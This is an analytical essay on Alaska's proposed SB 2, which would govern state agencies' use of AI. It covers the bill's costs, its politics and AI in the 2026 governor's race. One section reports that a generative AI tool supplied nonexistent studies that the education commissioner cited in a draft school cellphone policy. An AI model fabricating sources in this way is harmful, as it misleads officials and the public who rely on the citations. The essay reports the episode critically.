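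In December 2024, the trade news site StateScoop reported that the Department of Revenue would replace the dividend's application system with one that used AI and shortened reviews. The magazine Government Technology reported that the state expected the new system to improve fraud prevention and be fully available in 2026. If the AI helps decide who gets paid, SB 2 would have applied in full, because that is a decision about a person's finances.

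StateScoop reported in May 2025 that the state also planned a myAlaska phone app with about 50 services and an AI function to help people find them. That November, the Alaska Office of Information Technology asked vendors in *myAlaska Mobile Application Enhancement* (2025) about adding AI agents that could complete government transactions for a user, fill in forms and check eligibility. It also asked for audit trails, explanations of what the AI did, and ways for people to override it. The request was not an offer to buy anything, and Government Technology noted that it stopped short of a full plan.

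SB 2's duties might not apply if an AI agent wrongly tells a resident not to bother applying. That advice can do as much harm as a refusal, but the agency has arguably made no decision. The facial recognition login that the state wanted could also violate SB 2, which bans biometric identification in any AI system that an agency uses for consequential decisions. If the same app checks eligibility for a benefit, a court could treat the whole app as one such system. An exception for people who choose to unlock their own account with their face would solve this.

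The University of Alaska would have had to follow SB 2 too, because the bill counts it as a state agency. In September 2026 its regents considered a policy that would require each of its three campuses to have an AI plan for students, faculty and staff (Diep, 2026, *University of Alaska regents consider draft AI policy*). SB 2 would clearly have covered a generative system that screened job applicants there. It is less certain that the bill would have covered student admissions, because the 2024 definition lists employment and finances but not education. The original wording, which used the phrase "significant effect", would have covered them.

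### The invented studies

The best-known mistake with AI in Alaska's government involved false citations in a draft about cellphones in schools, not a decision about an individual. In October 2024 the state school board adopted a resolution that told the education department to write a model policy restricting cellphones in class, according to the Alaska Department of Education and Early Development's *State Board of Education Approves Cell Phone Model Policy Resolution* (2024). The Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024), a story from the Alaska Beacon, reported that four of the six sources cited in the draft on the department's website were studies that did not exist. A spokesman had written the draft, and the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had then used generative AI to look for more sources. The department first called the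 false citations placeholders. Bishop later acknowledged using AI and said that no discernible harm had resulted.

SB 2 would almost certainly not have applied. The board and the department are state agencies and the tool was generative, but a request for a model policy is not a consequential decision about anyone. The department would have had no duty to list the tool, assess it or tell the public about it. A lawsuit for gross negligence does not require a consequential decision, but the plaintiff would have to show personal harm. A short rule requiring officials to check every source an AI tool supplies, and to say when they have used such a tool in a public document, would have done more here than anything in the bill.

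The episode also shows how the human review that SB 2 offers people like the nurse could fail. Bishop said she had noticed the error before the meeting and sent board members corrected citations. But the corrected document still cited a fictitious 2019 study, and the link beside it led to research on a different question. An official hearing an appeal could miss an error in the same way unless they check the original records instead of just rereading the software's output.

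## Why Hughes would leave private developers alone, and what the rules would cost

SB 2 would protect the nurse from the state licensing board but not from a private employer. If a hospital in Anchorage used the same software to decide whom to interview, it would owe the nurse no notice and no human review. Hughes deliberately left private companies out. In the 2025 slides, Hughes and Preston repeated an argument from the year before, that rules for companies that build or use AI would "stifle innovation" and that it would be "a fool's errand" for a state with so few people to try to write them. They also repeated Hughes's reason for states to act at all, that "Congress is unlikely to unite on parameters and best practices anytime soon."

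### Can a small state regulate AI companies?

Alaska has fewer than 750,000 people, so a California developer that disliked an Alaskan rule could stop selling there and lose little revenue. The state would also need specialists to check whether other developers complied. "Fool's errand" is therefore a fair description of an Alaskan law on how companies build AI. But a market that small can't do much to slow innovation, which weakens the other half of the argument. Alaskans would more likely be harmed by losing access to some products.

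The argument is much weaker for deployment, meaning the use of a finished system by a business. A hospital or landlord in Alaska cannot easily move away, and the state already regulates both. A rule that employers must tell applicants about screening software would require nothing from the developer. Tom Begich, a Democratic candidate for governor, cited Illinois as a state with such a rule in his response to the candidate questionnaire in *Alaska governor's race survey* (Herz, 2026). Hughes's slide did not separate development from deployment, although only development is mostly outside Alaska's control.

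Her bills did put some duties on private parties. Campaigns had to label deepfakes, and a company selling AI to the state for consequential decisions had to meet federal security standards. Purchasing is probably the best way for a small state to influence developers, since a vendor that wants the contract has to accept the terms. SB 2 used it only to require security and privacy controls, but could also have required vendors to supply test results or explain how their systems reach a decision.

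Connecticut is a useful comparison because Hughes told the State Affairs Committee in April 2024 that she had worked on the issue with James Maroney, a state senator there. In 2023 Connecticut passed a law requiring an inventory of its agencies' AI systems, much like the one in Hughes's bills. Maroney then tried to extend regulation to private companies that build AI or use it for important decisions. The Senate passed his bill in April 2024. Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, worried about its effect on innovation and threatened a veto, and the House never voted on it. A 2025 version also passed the Senate and died in the House.

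Connecticut has almost five times as many people as Alaska, so this history supports Hughes's political judgment in taking up the part of Maroney's programme that could pass. But the history is not evidence that such rules stifle innovation, because neither bill took effect. Colorado did enact a law on private AI in 2024, but before companies had to comply, it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

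### Technology neutrality and the drone comparison

Hughes wanted rules that would outlast particular products, an approach she called technology neutrality. A neutral law against spying on a neighbour, for example, applies whether the camera is on a drone or a ladder. According to Alaska State Legislature minutes, she told the committee in 2024 that aviation rules had been general when she worked on unmanned aircraft, and that the deepfake section could likewise cover images altered by hand. The later texts covered such images.

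She made an exception for state agencies, whose use of generative AI she thought might need closer legal scrutiny. SB 2 therefore makes no distinction between photographs faked with AI and those faked by other means, but it does distinguish when an agency uses AI in refusing a licence.

The drone story also supports her case for leaving developers alone less than it seems to. Alaska could welcome drones partly because a federal regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), already controlled the airspace and set conditions for flying in it. Even the test site that Hughes was proud of was an FAA site. AI had no equivalent regulator, as her own complaint about Congress implied, and a state takes a bigger risk by promoting an industry when nobody is looking after safety.

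### Acting before Congress

Congress did agree on one narrow part of the subject. On 28 April 2025, the day before SB 2's hearing, the US House gave final approval to the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A year earlier, Hughes had told the committee that federal law did not make social media companies take down posts. The act changed that for these intimate images when it became law, but it does not cover election deepfakes or decisions by state agencies.

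Her forecast about broader rules held up well through 2025, when the main argument in Washington was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them.

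That order gave Hughes's choice of subject an advantage she could hardly have foreseen in 2024. It instructed the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on a government's own purchase and use of AI, which the longer half of SB 2 covers. It made no such exception for election deepfakes. Hughes's bill would have been a more likely target if she had followed Maroney in seeking to regulate private companies.

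Her general politics suggest she would dislike federal limits on state law. Sabbatini (2026), in *Shelley Hughes hoping legislative achievements elevate her among a dozen Republicans*, quotes a February 2026 column in which she wrote of "resisting federal overreach". But the column was about land, resources and industry, so it is weak evidence of her views on AI. A Republican who wants fewer burdens on business might welcome one national standard for AI.

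If Congress will not regulate private AI and small states should not try, as her two claims together suggest, only the large states are left to do it. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, one of Hughes's Democratic rivals, accepted something like this when he told Herz that the federal government was "totally flat-footed" and supported the states that had regulated the industry in its absence. Alaskans might benefit from such laws if companies changed their products everywhere, but they would have no vote on what the laws required.

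### Industry pushback and the end of published assessments

The bill left private developers alone, but Hughes told the committee that companies which had welcomed its approach had begun to push back, according to Alaska State Legislature minutes for 23 April 2024. She said she did not want to stifle innovation, but the legislature had a responsibility to Alaskans and needed to find a balance. She also cited Pew Research Center data that 70 per cent of Americans were nervous about AI and wanted a framework for its responsible use.

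The industry was divided. Jeremy Creech of Wasilla, who had worked in technology, testified that he had shown the new draft to others in the field, who generally thought its changes were necessary. He valued the transparency it would bring to the state's use of generative AI.

That draft also removed the duty to publish impact assessments. Hughes said the industry had asked for the change because publication could damage a developer or vendor. Under the new text, the agency head would review how well a tool worked. Hughes thought the public would still be warned, because removing a tool from the published inventory would signal a problem.

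The concern about vendors is reasonable up to a point, but it doesn't require withholding the whole assessment. An assessment covers cybersecurity risks, and publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. Publication might also reveal to competitors how the vendor's product works. An agency could remove these sensitive details and still publish the error rates, the findings on discrimination and the steps it had taken in response.

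Removal from the inventory is a poor substitute. SB 2 requires the Department of Administration to remove any system an agency no longer uses, whatever the reason, so a tool that wrongly rejected applicants would disappear just like one whose contract had expired. Residents would have to compare the new list with an old one to notice the removal, and they could do so only after the agency had stopped using the tool.

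Suppose an assessment found that the licensing board's software wrongly flagged a third of applicants with gaps in their work history. The board could keep using the software after consulting the commissioner of administration. The public inventory would show a recent assessment date, which might look reassuring. The nurse's lawyer would not know that the board had kept using the software despite the finding, a fact that could help prove gross negligence.

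People who know to ask might still be able to get the assessment, which is better than secrecy but doesn't help anyone else. The Alaska State Legislature text of SB 2 makes one type of information confidential, the description of systems that the Department of Public Safety uses in investigations. It has no similar rule for impact assessments, so a journalist could request one under the Alaska Public Records Act, though the agency might withhold parts of it.

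In her February 2025 sponsor statement, Hughes still promised "a review and public report" of each system's benefits, risks and effects on individuals, although she had already given up that safeguard. The bill she had introduced three weeks earlier required agencies to give their assessments only to the Department of Administration. The April slides correctly described the duty as a check on whether a system worked and should stay in use. The Alaska State Legislature bill page lists both documents for the April hearing, so senators had two conflicting accounts of the same provision. Much of the statement repeats the 2024 version, so the likeliest explanation is that nobody updated it.

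### What the rules would cost

Money was the other obstacle. According to Alaska State Legislature minutes, Kawasaki said at SB 2's hearing that the fiscal note included $5.6 million for operations and $2.5 million for contractual services. Adding the two gives $8.1 million, which almost certainly overstates the cost.

The Alaska Department of Administration's *Fiscal Note* (2024), written for SB 177, shows why. The state's standard form includes contractual services in total operating costs. The estimated first-year total in 2024 was $5.375 million, including $2.525 million for contractors to design and install a system for tracking AI. Kawasaki's two figures are so close to these that the 2025 note probably also included the smaller sum in the larger.

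| 2024 estimate for SB 177 | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen programmers | $2,686,000 | $2,686,000 |
| Contractors, software and other services | $2,625,000 | $135,000 |
| Equipment and supplies | $64,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $5,375,000 | $2,829,000 |

Nearly half of the first-year cost would therefore not recur. Most of the rest was pay for sixteen full-time programmers, fifteen in the departments and a more senior one in the Office of Information Technology. Smith, the state's chief information officer, prepared the estimate and wrote that the office could not absorb the extra work.

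Hughes thought the cost was unnecessary. She told the committee in 2025 that responsible use of AI should streamline work, not require more staff, and could save the state money over time. This confuses the savings from using AI with the cost of checking it. A department that buys software to sort applications may well save staff time, but it would save that time whether or not SB 2 passed. The fiscal note estimated the cost of listing and checking the software, which is extra work however useful the software is.

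She could have made the better objection that the 2024 estimate didn't match the amended bill. Smith prepared it in January for the original bill, which covered rules-based software as well as generative AI. The committee then limited the inventory and assessments to generative systems, but the same estimate accompanied the amended bill when it left committee in April. The note's analysis also began with two paragraphs about raising the legal age for tobacco, evidently left over from a different bill.

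Sixteen programmers also look excessive, since none of the AI tools that Smith described in early 2025 made decisions about residents. Smith told the committee in his slides that his office was already helping departments evaluate uses of AI. In April 2025 a Senate subcommittee asked that office, in a draft budget, for a plan setting out the uses, costs and expected benefits of AI projects (Legislative Finance Division, *Wordage Report*, 2025). Some of the work needed for an inventory was therefore under way or expected without SB 2.

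If the senior programmer could do the job alone at first, the estimate's figures imply a running cost of about $325,000 a year, including software, training and legal fees. The state would also have to pay for the tracking system, unless a spreadsheet was enough for a handful of entries. But the work could grow quickly. In Colorado, suppliers added generative AI features to ordinary business software that state agencies used, and the state's technology office had to catalogue those products and evaluate their risks.

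A Texas estimate offers a rough check. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated that a bill there would require ten new employees and cost about $4 million a year after the first year. Under the bill, the state's technology department would collect information on agencies' AI systems and review how agencies deployed their technology. The duties were different, so the totals are not directly comparable. But Texas has around forty times Alaska's population, and it is hard to see why Alaska would need more new staff than Texas.

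The estimate also created another hurdle for SB 2, which had not yet left its first committee. Kawasaki said in 2025 that the Finance Committee would have to review the bill.

### AI in the campaign for governor

In her campaign, Hughes gave more attention to what AI could save. KTOO's *Palmer state Sen. Shelley Hughes announces campaign for governor* reported that at the launch in July 2025 she called herself a "limited government gal" and said AI could help streamline the state's operations. Before the August 2026 primary, she wrote in answer to Herz that AI would automate routine tasks and free state employees for direct services, and that "AI won't replace humans".

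In the same answer, Hughes promised privacy protections, strict limits on how systems access and store data, "defined use cases where risks and benefits are understood", and validated outputs. She also described her earlier bill, which provided for human oversight, appeals and regular reviews. She did not say whether she would bring the bill back or order agencies to follow its rules. As governor, she could have ordered an inventory and human review without waiting for a committee, but a successor could have cancelled the order, and it could not have created the bill's right to sue.

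Some rivals were more specific about algorithmic decisions. Lesil McGuire, a Republican former senator, promised that any algorithmic decision on permits, benefits or hiring would be explainable and could be appealed to a human. Click Bishop, another Republican, said humans must keep making such decisions. Hughes's list of promises included no equivalent, although her bill guaranteed a human review.

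When Alaska Public Media asked Hughes in August how she would balance the budget, she talked about auditing agencies, appointing an inspector general and cutting long-vacant posts. AI did not come up anywhere in the interview, in Sabbatini's profile or in the excerpt published as KMXT's *Interview with Shelley Hughes, 2026 gubernatorial candidate* (2026).

Hughes also wanted to attract AI companies to Alaska. *Fiscal Strength*, from her campaign for governor, proposed to "Position Alaska for AI data centers and tech hubs", using cheap power to draw them and widen the tax base. It also promised lower regulatory and tax burdens for business in general. The platform includes no AI safeguards or conditions for data centres.

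The small-population argument does not apply to data centres, because they need Alaskan land, permits and electricity, so the state can set terms before anyone builds. Outgoing governor Mike Dunleavy had also courted the industry, yet in May 2026 the state Senate passed SB 250, a bill to regulate large data centres, and sent it to the House, according to *After Local Zoning* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Of the candidates who outlasted Hughes, Kreiss-Tomkins and Bernadette Wilson advised caution, while Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor saw an economic opportunity, according to Brooks's *Where do Alaska's four governor candidates stand on data centers?* (2026).

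Power supply was the main practical difficulty with Hughes's proposal. She told KMXT in May 2026 that the Southcentral region, which includes Anchorage, might need brownouts if severe winters came before new gas supplies. Her platform put cheap energy from hydropower and gas first, but it left unclear whether data centres would have to wait for that power or bring new generating capacity of their own, which McGuire made a condition of welcoming them.
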